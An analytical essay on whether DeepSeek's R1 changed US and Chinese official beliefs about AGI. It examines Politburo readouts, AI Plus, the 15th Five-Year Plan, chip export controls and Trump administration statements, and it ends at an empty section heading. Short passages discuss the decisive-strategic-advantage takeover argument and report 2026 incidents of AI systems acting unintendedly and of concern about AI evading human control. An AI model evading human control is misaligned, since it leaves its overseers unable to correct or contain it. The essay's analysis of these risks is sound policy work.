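Investors reacted first. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%, taking roughly $600 billion off the company's value (Nusca, 2025). Investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more chips, and DeepSeek seemed to have managed with few. *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025) gives the case against selling, which is that when something becomes cheaper to use, people often use so much more of it that total spending rises. The fall reflected what investors thought about demand for chips, and isn't evidence that they expected AGI any earlier or later than before.

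The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). The comparison is more apt than it first appears, because the United States was already planning its own satellite when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Americans were shocked much more by the Soviets getting there first than by the fact that a satellite could reach orbit.

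Trump told House Republicans on the same Monday that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries" and that Americans had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also welcomed the news, since companies might now get the same results without "spending billions and billions". He would probably not have talked about R1 as a way to save money if he thought it had brought a decisive technology within China's reach. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed "the AI race will be very competitive". Neither man's remarks were about AGI or when future advances in AI would arrive.

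American politicians and analysts drew two main conclusions, and many drew both. The first was that the United States should build faster. Sacks argued that R1 proved Trump was right to scrap Biden's AI safety rules, because China put no such limits on its companies, but Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive rules. Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases, and Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Trump had already announced the biggest building plan, the $500 billion Stargate project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, the week before, so it was not part of this reaction.

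The other conclusion was that Washington should tighten its chip controls. On 29 January the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025) asked the White House to consider restricting Nvidia's H20, a chip that American companies could still sell to China. They wrote that DeepSeek's new model had made extensive use of it. DeepSeek reported in its papers that it trained on a different chip, the H800, but it may have run the model for customers on H20s, which are well suited to that work.

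By contrast, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to do more with less. Lin and Heim replied that if scarcity produced better AI, small companies with hardly any chips would be leading the field. Their argument is more persuasive, but R1 was a poor test of the policy. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 Nvidia chips before the controls began, and Nvidia had designed another chip, the H800, to comply with the first version of the rules, so it was legal to export until October 2023. Even so, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named the "embargo on high-end chips" as his company's main constraint.

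In April, the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell H20s to China. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion that quarter. The licence requirement looks like a costly signal, though Nvidia bore most of the cost and the administration didn't stick to it. By July the administration was preparing to let the sales resume, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). The argument for resuming them was that they would spread American technology and fund its next generation. That argument is easier to defend if AI is an important export industry than if AGI is a few years away and the winner gains lasting dominance.

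Congress was more worried. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told a House committee that he was "stunned" by how fast China had caught up. Ten months earlier he had told Congress that American AI companies were firmly in the lead. In April the Select Committee published a report on DeepSeek, in which an unnamed American AI executive said China was only three months behind. According to BusinessNow.mt, a Maltese news site, the committee also wanted the government to prepare for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI and to monitor China's progress towards AGI specifically. So some in Congress took AGI seriously, but R1 can't have first put it on the agenda, because the call for an AGI Manhattan Project came two months before R1.

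### The Chinese reaction

Liang met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January, the day R1 came out, at a meeting where Li asked for comments on his annual work report. In ChinaTalk's debate over whether China was racing to AGI, the Believer lists this meeting among the signs that DeepSeek had changed the situation. But officials must have invited Liang before the rest of the world had noticed R1. They probably had V3 in mind, or the company's growing reputation at home.

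The Skeptic looked at what came of the meeting. The work report Li delivered in March promoted the AI Plus initiative, "the extensive application of large AI models", and phones and computers with AI built in. Nothing in the text suggests that Liang got a national effort to build AGI, if he had asked for one.

R1 was already famous when Xi met Liang on 17 February at a gathering of heads of private companies, but the best seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and the carmaker BYD. The Skeptic argues that Xi wanted to show that the state's crackdown on technology companies was over, and that DeepSeek was a useful success to display. The Believer points out that Huawei designs China's AI chips, but Huawei also makes phones and telecoms equipment. Meeting a Chinese leader also doesn't guarantee lasting support. A previous premier praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013,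 and regulators later cracked down on his company.

Outside these meetings, companies and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek. Companies added it to products ranging from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners, and local governments began using it for paperwork and to answer residents' questions. Open weights made this possible by letting an office run the model on its own machines without sending its data to anyone. Few of these users needed an opinion about AGI. A district government only had to decide that the chatbot was good enough for its current work, and perhaps that its superiors would approve.

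Some investors and companies changed their minds about AGI, or said they had. In February 2025 the venture capitalist Allen Zhu Xiaohu, who had called believers in AGI "delusional" a year earlier, said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". Alibaba promised more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal. Zhu's remark is the clearest sign in China of a changed belief about AGI itself, but it is a qualified statement from one investor.

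Around the beginning of March, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that they might give away information about China's progress, or that the Americans might detain them, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018. Chinese researchers gain a lot from contact with American ones. If the report is right, Beijing was willing to give up some of that contact, which suggests it now thought its AI experts knew things worth protecting. But a government would give the same advice about any technology it considered strategic, whether or not it expected AGI.

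### What R1 persuaded Beijing of

One common reading of these events is that R1 persuaded China's leaders that AGI was near and that China could win the race to it. The other is that R1 persuaded them that good models were now cheap and ready to use across the economy.

The first reading combines two beliefs, one about when AGI will arrive and one about who can get there first, and the evidence for the second is much stronger. Chinese leaders had good reason to feel more confident about catching up, and Xi's meeting and the travel advice both suggest that they did. There is almost no evidence for the belief about timing, and ChinaTalk found no clear evidence in early 2025 that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. If they had concluded that AGI was near and that China could get there first, the obvious step would have been to gather the country's scattered chips for DeepSeek, which was short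 of them. There is no public sign that the government did this.

The leaders may have changed their minds in private and not yet acted. Ten weeks is a short time, and the Party tends to publish its conclusions late. The Politburo's next big statement on AI came at a study session in April. But the evidence from January to March fits the second reading much better, though that reading needs one correction. Beijing already had a policy of using AI throughout the economy, called AI Plus, before R1 was released. R1 gave it a free Chinese model to use in carrying out that policy.

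In Washington, too, the belief that changed was about who could reach AGI first. Thierer said as much, and Trump and Sacks both talked about competition. Nolan thought R1 had reinvigorated American companies' push towards AGI, but her examples, Altman bringing releases forward and Meta setting up war rooms, show companies reacting to a rival. Before DeepSeek was widely known, those companies already expected AGI soon.

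After R1, both capitals saw the American lead as smaller. This doesn't count as convergence, because they had broadly agreed about the lead before R1 and seem to have broadly agreed about it afterwards. There is no good evidence that either government changed its view of when AGI would arrive. R1 did make it more tempting for Americans to make the mistake of treating China's progress as proof of its intentions. DeepSeek had come within months of the frontier and its founder wanted to build AGI, but the Chinese government was mostly interested in putting the model to use.

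## The April 2025 Politburo study session and the plans that followed

On 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, the Politburo held only its second study session on AI. The first was in October 2018. If R1 had persuaded Xi Jinping that AGI was near, the session was a good opportunity to say so to the officials who would have to act on it.

The session itself was a modest signal. The Politburo holds one about every six weeks, and People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习* lists sessions on religion, disaster relief and the history of China's borderlands. Xi's remarks matter more than the choice of subject, because ministries turn them into plans.

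### What Xi told the Politburo

The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Writing about the session in the *Forum* of Stanford University's DigiChina project, Helen Toner of CSET describes Zheng as an old-school machine learning researcher who works on computer vision rather than the areas that were booming. The Politburo could have invited Zhu Songchun, who had been promoting AGI for years. Its choice of Zheng suggests that the session was a general briefing on AI, although the Politburo probably chooses lecturers more for their eminence than for their specialism.

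CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the readout in full. Xi began by demanding that China be self-reliant in AI and that it be "strongly oriented toward applications". He conceded that China was behind in places and told officials to "face disparities head-on". To catch up, he told them to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, so that China's AI would use technology the country controlled.

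Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another of DigiChina's contributors, reads the passage on chips as a direct response to American policy. He thinks China's leaders increasingly sensed that the United States meant to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. If so, Xi was reacting to an American belief about AGI that he did not necessarily share.

Xi asked for research breakthroughs in "basic theory, methods, and tools" and wanted AI to speed up discovery in every other science. He said more about applications. Because China had plentiful data, a complete industrial base and a huge market, he wanted companies to take the lead in bringing AI into industry. The government would help them through tax policy, procurement, computing infrastructure and AI education at every level.

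Xi also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, told DigiChina that no Chinese leader had described the risks of AI that way before, and that safety rarely gets a whole paragraph in documents at this level. Xi wanted systems for monitoring the technology, giving early warning of risks and responding to emergencies. He didn't name any specific risks, so he may have meant deepfakes, loss of control, or both.

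The readout doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and it gives no date by which AI would reach any level of ability. The omission of AGI is a little surprising because the Politburo had used the term in April 2023. But Toner points out that the readout doesn't mention large language models either. China's leaders certainly knew about those, since DeepSeek had just spread across the country. The omission of AGI is therefore weak evidence that they weren't thinking about it or that Zheng's lecture didn't cover it.

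### What had changed since 2018

DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the readout of the earlier session, at which Gao Wen of Peking University lectured. Much of the language is the same as in the April 2025 readout. In both years Xi called AI a "strategic technology" and asked for it to be safe, reliable and controllable.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientists should enter the "no man's land" at the frontier and seek disruptive breakthroughs | Breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools |
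| Self-reliance | China should hold core technologies "in our own hands" | The same, with chips and basic software singled out |
| Applications | A long list, from medicine and elderly care to policing | Mostly industry, with companies in the lead |
| Risk | A few lines on studying and preventing potential risks | A full paragraph on "unprecedented" risks, with monitoring and emergency response |
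| Other countries | AI as a way to gain the initiative in global competition | Competition, plus AI as a public good for poorer countries |

Xi's language about research was bolder in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, than in 2025. In both years he was probably talking about scientific leadership in general. If his calls for frontier breakthroughs were a sign of interest in AGI, that interest would have fallen just as the technology took off. He put more emphasis on chips in 2025 because Washington had since cut off China's supply of the best ones. He also put more emphasis on risk, which is the one change in the readout that might reflect a new belief about where AI was going.

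### What the 70% and 90% targets measure

Four months later the State Council issued AI Plus in a document that CSET translated as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

These percentages refer to the "penetration rate" of two kinds of product, new-generation smart terminals and AI agents, not to the share of the economy that will run on AI. The document's examples of terminals are internet-connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables such as watches. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+”Action Plan*, a summary for European standards bodies, is looser, treating terminals and agents as only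 examples of the AI applications to be counted.

Neither version defines the percentages, which could refer to shares of people, households, companies or devices sold. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could get most of the way to 70% through ordinary phone upgrades, without any advance towards AGI.

Most of the document takes the same approach. Officials are to promote AI for breeding crops, running power and data networks, matching supply to demand, teaching children and keeping old people company. Ministries then wrote their own versions. The manufacturing version, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for officials to pick 1,000 companies as examples for others to copy.

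Other passages are more ambitious. The State Council expects "revolutionary leaps for productive forces", which is about as strong as Marxist language on technology gets. It wants research on new model architectures, faster progress on very large computing clusters, and young scientists who will explore AI's "uncharted territories", which echoes Xi's 2018 phrase "no man's land". A government that saw AI as just another industry wouldn't write this way. But the State Council sets no goal of matching human abilities, and the last of its three dates is 2035, when China should have "fully entered" an intelligent economy and society.

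### A clause in the five-year plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed on 12 March 2026, mentions AGI, or something close to it. In the sentence quoted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, the plan encourages work on agents, robots, swarms and AI that handles several kinds of data, then calls on China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

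Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Whether that is correct depends on how one interprets the 2017 AI plan, which used the same Chinese term in a passage on mathematical models. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina, makes the safer claim that the term had not appeared in a major national document since the Politburo used it in 2023.

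The 2023 dispute over how to translate the term came up again. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, argues in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) for translating it as "general-purpose" AI, but the rest of the plan counts against this reading. The plan also calls for developing general-purpose large models, alongside specialized ones for particular industries. China already has many general-purpose models, so it would not need to explore paths to them. In 2023 the Politburo probably meant ChatGPT and its successors, but by 2026 the planners seem to have meant something that didn't exist yet.

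The mention of AGI in the five-year plan doesn't show how much priority the planners gave it. As aisafetychina notes, "exploring" paths implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one route. Premier Li Qiang left AGI out of his annual work report, delivered at the same meeting of the legislature. Costigan reasonably concludes that the government sees AGI as a subject for a five-year plan but not as urgent enough for an annual one.

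AI in general got far more attention in the new plan than in the 2021 plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told DigiChina that mentions of AI rose from six to 52. aisafetychina counts only 30 in the new plan, so such counts are weak evidence. The planners promised "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, thinks Beijing now regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

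But according to aisafetychina, the 2026 plan is organized around putting AI to productive use and takes many phrases almost word for word from AI Plus, whereas the 2021 plan treated AI mainly as a frontier of scientific research. AI also became much more important to China's planners between the two plans.

The plan also includes Xi's remarks on risk. It calls for safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, nearly the same list he gave the Politburo eleven months earlier. The only dangers it names are misuse of data, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, none of which requires AGI or even a model as good as today's.

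### The Politburo in 2026

There is no sign of a third study session on AI in 2026. The January session was on "future industries", a category in which the five-year plan puts AI-controlled robots on the same level as quantum technology, brain–computer interfaces, 6G and nuclear fusion. The April session was on natural disasters. The People's Daily list ends there, so it doesn't include the 26th session, held some time before the 27th on 30 July. If the 26th had been on AI, it would probably have attracted as much comment as the 2025 session did.

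The July session was on the armed forces. Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technology" and for gradually building an "intelligentized" military system, according to Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026). Drones and targeting systems fit that description, and neither requires AGI. The word "gradually" also doesn't suggest that he expected a sudden change in the balance of power.

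On the same day, the Politburo reviewed the economy, as it had in April 2023 when it first mentioned general AI. This time its instructions on AI were to deepen AI Plus, develop new forms of the intelligent economy and improve AI governance, Harbin's city broadcaster reported in *此行间·下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？* (HRB冰城新闻, 2026). The two meetings are comparable because the same body was reviewing the economy in both, three years apart. Between them, AI gained a national programme and a governance agenda.

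### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The additions include technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies had until 15 November to comment but had to start registering some transfers immediately, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

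Most of the business that Chinese AI companies do abroad could continue under these controls. The controls would apply when a company installs a model containing restricted technology abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that a company has already published, as DeepSeek did with R1, would be exempt. These details make it harder to read the controls as evidence that China was willing to sell less AI abroad, perhaps because it thought the technology would soon be decisive.

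The draft's criteria also have little to do with AGI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and of agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Because the ban depends on secrets and customers, it would cover a mediocre model trained on secret data but exempt China's most capable model once its maker had published it. If officials feared giving away a lead in AGI, they would have been more concerned to restrict the most capable model than the mediocre one.

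One analyst told the Global Times that "core" large models were in the banned category and "important" ones in the restricted category, so officials may grade models partly by capability. The commerce ministry itself cited misuse, including systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. AsiaOne connects this concern about existing frontier AI to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had worried Beijing.

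Beijing had considered a more expensive measure, which was to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Those companies would have lost foreign customers, and the restriction would have been better evidence that the government saw its best models as too valuable or too dangerous to share. The October draft does not restrict that access.

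### The case that AGI is central

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation made the best-documented case that Beijing is pursuing AGI in October 2025, after AI Plus and before the five-year plan. He thinks Beijing wants both AGI and AI adoption, so it is a mistake to ask which one it wants. In his view, each helps the other. Adoption brings growth and political support, while frontier research frees China from foreign technology and opens the way to AGI. He calls AGI a "top-priority project" of the Party's planners.

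His strongest evidence is local. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI and helped run a contest that attracted more than 300 teams, with subsidies for winners who moved there. Inner Mongolia's contest drew more than 120 companies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai launched a programme that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. These officials used the term and funded work under that name. But both contests had "application" in their titles, so the Anhui and Inner Mongolia officials may have been using "general AI" as a fashionable name for whatever came after ChatGPT. Shanghai's programme looks more like a real research agenda.

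Johnson tends to replace the wording of the national plans with stronger terms. In June 2025 the industry ministry called for coordinating "general large models" with models for particular industries, and he concludes that AGI was now part of the "operating system" of industrial strategy. But a general large model is one with many uses, like DeepSeek's V3, rather than one built for steelworks or hospitals. The five-year plan contains almost the same phrase, and aisafetychina takes it as a sign that Beijing is not relying entirely on scaling up large models.

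He also writes that AI Plus made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but the benchmark consists of cars, phones, watches and software agents. He quotes Xi as telling the Politburo in 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity", which recalls American talk of a decisive advantage. The Chinese phrase, *zhanling xianji*, is closer to "get in early", and officials use it about all sorts of industries.

Still, Johnson is right that these plans don't require China to choose between adoption and AGI. The five-year plan also lends some support to his claim that general AI had become an explicit policy goal, since it named general AI five months after he wrote that. But it did so in only one clause, and Chinese planners would normally give a top-priority project much more than that. AI Plus, for example, got its own action plan.

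### The case that adoption comes first

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* calls the idea of a shared race "powerful, yet misleading". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the more specific argument to DigiChina that China's leaders believe they can win the competition with the United States through adoption. She points to what they did after ChatGPT, which is better evidence than any phrase in a readout. They improved access to computing power and data across the country and did not put key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

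Rinehart adds that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a Washington panel in spring 2025 why AI hadn't destabilized US-China relations more. Krejsa argued that if Xi believed what American labs were saying about AI, he would find even a narrow American lead "nearly intolerable". The simplest answer is that Xi didn't believe them. Triolo would answer that China's leaders were already alarmed and showed it by pushing for domestic chips. Both answers fit the facts, though China's leaders could fear falling behind in AI without fearing that they would lose a race to AGI.

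Rinehart's reading of the April 2025 session is also selective. He quotes Xi at length on applications, policy support and international cooperation, but does not quote the passages on winning superiority through basic research or on unprecedented risks. Johnson instead concentrates on superiority and breakthroughs. Either article alone would give a reader a badly skewed idea of the speech.

AI Plus has a similar problem as evidence. The State Council wrote it to promote adoption, so its focus on adoption shows little about how much Beijing cares about anything else. The five-year plan is a better test because it covers every priority at once. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes the plan as putting broad deployment ahead of an *exclusive* focus on frontier innovation, which leaves room for frontier research. Costigan seems about right that Beijing accepts AGI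 as a worthwhile goal for researchers but won't stake the country's future on it.

### Would a state that expected AGI write these plans?

Xi would want Chinese chips, more data centres, trained engineers and a way to respond to emergencies whether or not he privately expected AGI by 2030, so those parts of the plans can't help settle what he expects.

Other parts would be strange. The State Council's main numerical target for 2030 is for how widely people use smart devices and agents. The five-year plan has passages on retraining and support for workers, but the planners are also counting on AI's "job-creation effects". The head of China's planning agency projected in March 2026 that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) by 2030. The 2017 plan gave the same figure for 2030. If both define AI-related industries the same way, neither ChatGPT nor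 DeepSeek has led the planners to raise their forecast.

Nearly every page of these documents could read the same even if Xi had no expectation of AGI at all. The exception is the clause on general AI, which people who thought AGI impossible would have had no reason to include. Even that clause may have come more from scientists such as Zhu than from the top leaders.

The plans therefore fit a leadership that considers AGI possible and worth some research, but too distant or uncertain to plan around. That view differs only slightly from the mood at the Two Sessions of 2024. Beijing has moved towards Washington's view of how much AI matters, but mostly by giving more weight to AI that already exists.

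Published plans are limited evidence. A government that expected machines to replace most office workers might not want to tell them, and a secret AGI programme wouldn't appear in a five-year plan. But such a programme would need a large number of advanced chips, and the public plans are designed to share China's limited supply among as many users as possible.

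## How the Trump administration's language on advanced AI changed, 2025 to 2026

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, a month before China's State Council issued its own national plan, AI Plus. The American plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, although its title suggests a race with a finishing line. According to the plan, the country with the "largest AI ecosystem" would win, set the world's technical standards, and gain the most economically and militarily.

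A race like that has no end, because a country can lead for years, lose customers and win them back, as carmakers do. An official who thought AGI was three years away, and that whoever built it first would dominate the world permanently, would probably have described the contest differently.

### Exports and adoption in 2025

Much of America's AI Action Plan would have seemed familiar to officials in Beijing. The plan said that slow adoption by large, cautious organizations was holding back the benefits of AI more than a lack of good models. It proposed letting companies test AI under looser rules and called for the armed forces to adopt it faster. It also called for American companies to sell the "full stack" abroad, meaning chips, models, software and standards in one package. A government that had built its public services on American chips and models would find it expensive to switch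 to Huawei and DeepSeek later. Beijing hoped for a similar effect from the open models that Chinese companies were giving away.

Around the same time, The Wire China observed that the administration seemed more sceptical of AGI than Biden's had been and cared more about keeping American technology dominant worldwide. The administration still talked of a race that only one country could win. When asked in May 2025 about pausing AI development, Vice President JD Vance had worried that China would carry on and Americans would end up enslaved to "PRC-mediated AI".

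The scepticism became explicit in August, after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI were wrong. Those predictions assumed that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

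Sacks had good evidence that no take-off had begun, but much less about whether one would begin later, because the leading companies could be level until one pulled away. He acknowledged that the situation could change.

These changes brought Washington closer to Beijing, but less than their slogans suggest. Biden's officials had already complained that the government was too slow to use AI, so the American interest in adoption wasn't new. The change was that senior officials now dismissed the near-term dates for AGI that some of their predecessors had planned around. The Action Plan also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood, and it called for the government to test whether those systems could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

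### Selling the H200

In December 2025, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20 that Washington had argued over earlier in the year. The US government would take 25% of the revenue. Jake Sullivan, who had defended the original chip controls as Biden's national security adviser, told the *New York Times* that "this decision is nuts".

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the disagreement over chip exports to China depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive. If it is close, every advanced chip sold to China could help China develop it first. If it isn't, strict controls may achieve little while shutting American companies out of the world's largest chip market. Brookings sided with Trump because AI progress seemed to have reached a plateau. That was a poor prediction,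 since progress in 2026 was very fast, but Brookings was still right that the policy depends on believing superintelligence isn't close.

The H200 decision is better evidence of what the administration expected than anything Sacks wrote. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China in 2022 partly because some of them took AGI seriously. Trump reversed much of that policy, and a president who expected AGI within a few years, and thought it would settle the contest with China, would have been taking an enormous risk for a quarter of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. But Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the decision, Trump wanted a trade deal with Xi, and some officials thought that selling chips to China would slow the growth of Huawei's chip business. The decision therefore doesn't prove that Trump thought AGI was distant, though it's hard to reconcile with a firm belief that AGI was near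 and decisive.

### Bessent's "game over"

Four months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded as though he held that belief. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," he said at a *Wall Street Journal* event on 15 April 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* (2026). He put the American lead at three to six months. He also praised Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that only a few organizations could use it. Days earlier, he and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell had called in the big banks to discuss the danger it posed.

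Bessent gave no date for AGI, but he expected AI to start shaping daily life much more broadly in "a year, maybe 18 months", which would be some time in 2027. The State Council's first adoption target was for the same year. Bessent also discussed computing power in terms of ordinary competition. He estimated that the American share of the world's AI computing had risen from the 30–40% range to the 50–60% range, and he thought it would reach 70 to 80% within a few years.

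Bessent's account of the US lead varied. In late May he told a White House briefing that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* (2026). Six months could be called a substantial lead, but Bessent used the six-month figure to urge Americans on and "trailing substantially" to praise the administration's record. Neither is a careful estimate of who will reach AGI first.

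Bessent was more consistent about priorities. In May, while the two governments discussed AI guardrails in Beijing, he told CNBC that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The guardrails he described were meant to keep powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other groups outside government. In June he said that the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead, which he ranked above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He also thought the Chinese were willing to talk about AI only because the United States was winning.

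### Would the first to superintelligence win for good?

"Game over" is shorthand for a common argument among people who work on AI and national security. They call the prize a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that whoever holds it could impose their will on everyone else. For a lead of a few months to become permanent dominance, AI first has to speed up AI research enough for the lead to grow. The leading country then has to turn better AI into weapons or defences that its rival can't counter, and use them, or threaten to, before the rival catches up.

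Whether the lead grows depends on how AI improves. Suppose China is four months behind the United States. If each country's AI doubles in ability every four months, the American AI is always twice as capable as China's, and the lead stays at four months. But suppose each doubling speeds up the next, so that the first takes four months, the second two, the third one, and the fourth half a month. After seven and a half months, the American AI is 16 times as capable as it was at the start, while China's, following the same path four months later, hasn't doubled yet.

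Real research probably wouldn't follow that second pattern for long, because experiments need chips and time, and the easy improvements run out. A country that is behind can also steal a model, train its own on the leader's outputs, or copy published methods. But even a short burst of this kind could produce a very large gap, so the closeness of the leading companies today isn't enough to rule out this part of the argument.

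The military part is weaker. In an interview with Thompson, Matt Sheehan summarized Bessent's claim as the idea that a superintelligent China could "demolish our cyber and nuclear capabilities" and keep the United States subservient for ever. He said people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to accept. A country with nuclear weapons can deter an attack if it's likely to have a few missiles left afterwards. The attacker would therefore need to find every submarine and mobile launcher, or disable the systems that control them, at almost the same moment, with no chance to practise.

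Sheehan also raised the case of a country that invents a powerful tool it doesn't understand. Its leaders would have to risk their cities on advice they couldn't check. They might still do so if they feared that their rival was about to. A superintelligence might also find a way to win without attacking nuclear forces, for example by making its owner so rich that nobody could compete. Permanent dominance is therefore possible, but it depends on a series of uncertain steps, so "game over" overstates the case.

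Sheehan's summary is also stronger than Bessent's reported remarks from April to June, which were about winning or losing "AI" in general. Bessent could have said "game over" about chips, markets and the dollar without having a theory of superintelligence. Even if he did believe the full argument, the administration he served in had just agreed to sell H200 chips to China, the only rival he was worried about.

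### The calls to slow down

Worries about safety grew over the summer of 2026 as AI systems behaved in ways their makers hadn't intended. These worries included loss of control as well as criminal misuse of chatbots. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) connects the subject to six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour involving OpenAI. By mid-September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that concern about AI evading human control had intensified within days.

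On 12 September, just after an employee resigned over safety, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Amodei had warned about AI for years while building it as fast as his rivals. He now wrote that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that investing in safety wasn't enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He called for independent auditors to check the companies and for governments to cooperate on rules (Isaac 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

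Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The change of tone mattered because the heads of these companies had spent years telling Washington that it had to beat China to AGI. They had given up nothing yet, since a company that agrees to slow down if everyone else does makes no sacrifice until someone holds back a model. They also had a commercial reason to support a coordinated slowdown, because they were ahead and it might keep them there.

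The industry was divided. The most prominent executives on the other side, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, had long disagreed with Amodei. Huang said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, including his view that it was dangerous enough to need unusual caution. Nvidia would also sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that he wanted to give everyone a personal version of it.

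Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown even though he, like Amodei, expected very powerful AI soon. They disagreed about what to do about it, so opposing a slowdown isn't evidence of doubting AGI. Views also differed within Meta. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, later warned that superintelligence was coming soon and that people could hardly keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

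Trump sided with those who wanted to continue developing AI. According to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026), he dismissed safety concerns as a "hoax" and thought the only guardrail needed was a president with a high IQ. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported that on 21 September he said robots would not attack people any time soon. The next day he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

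His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a more careful version of the argument to the UN Security Council a day later. Kratsios opposed new international bodies that might hold back innovation, but he also promoted American work on testing models and coordinating cybersecurity. The positions in his speech are consistent with expecting AGI in two years or in fifty.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

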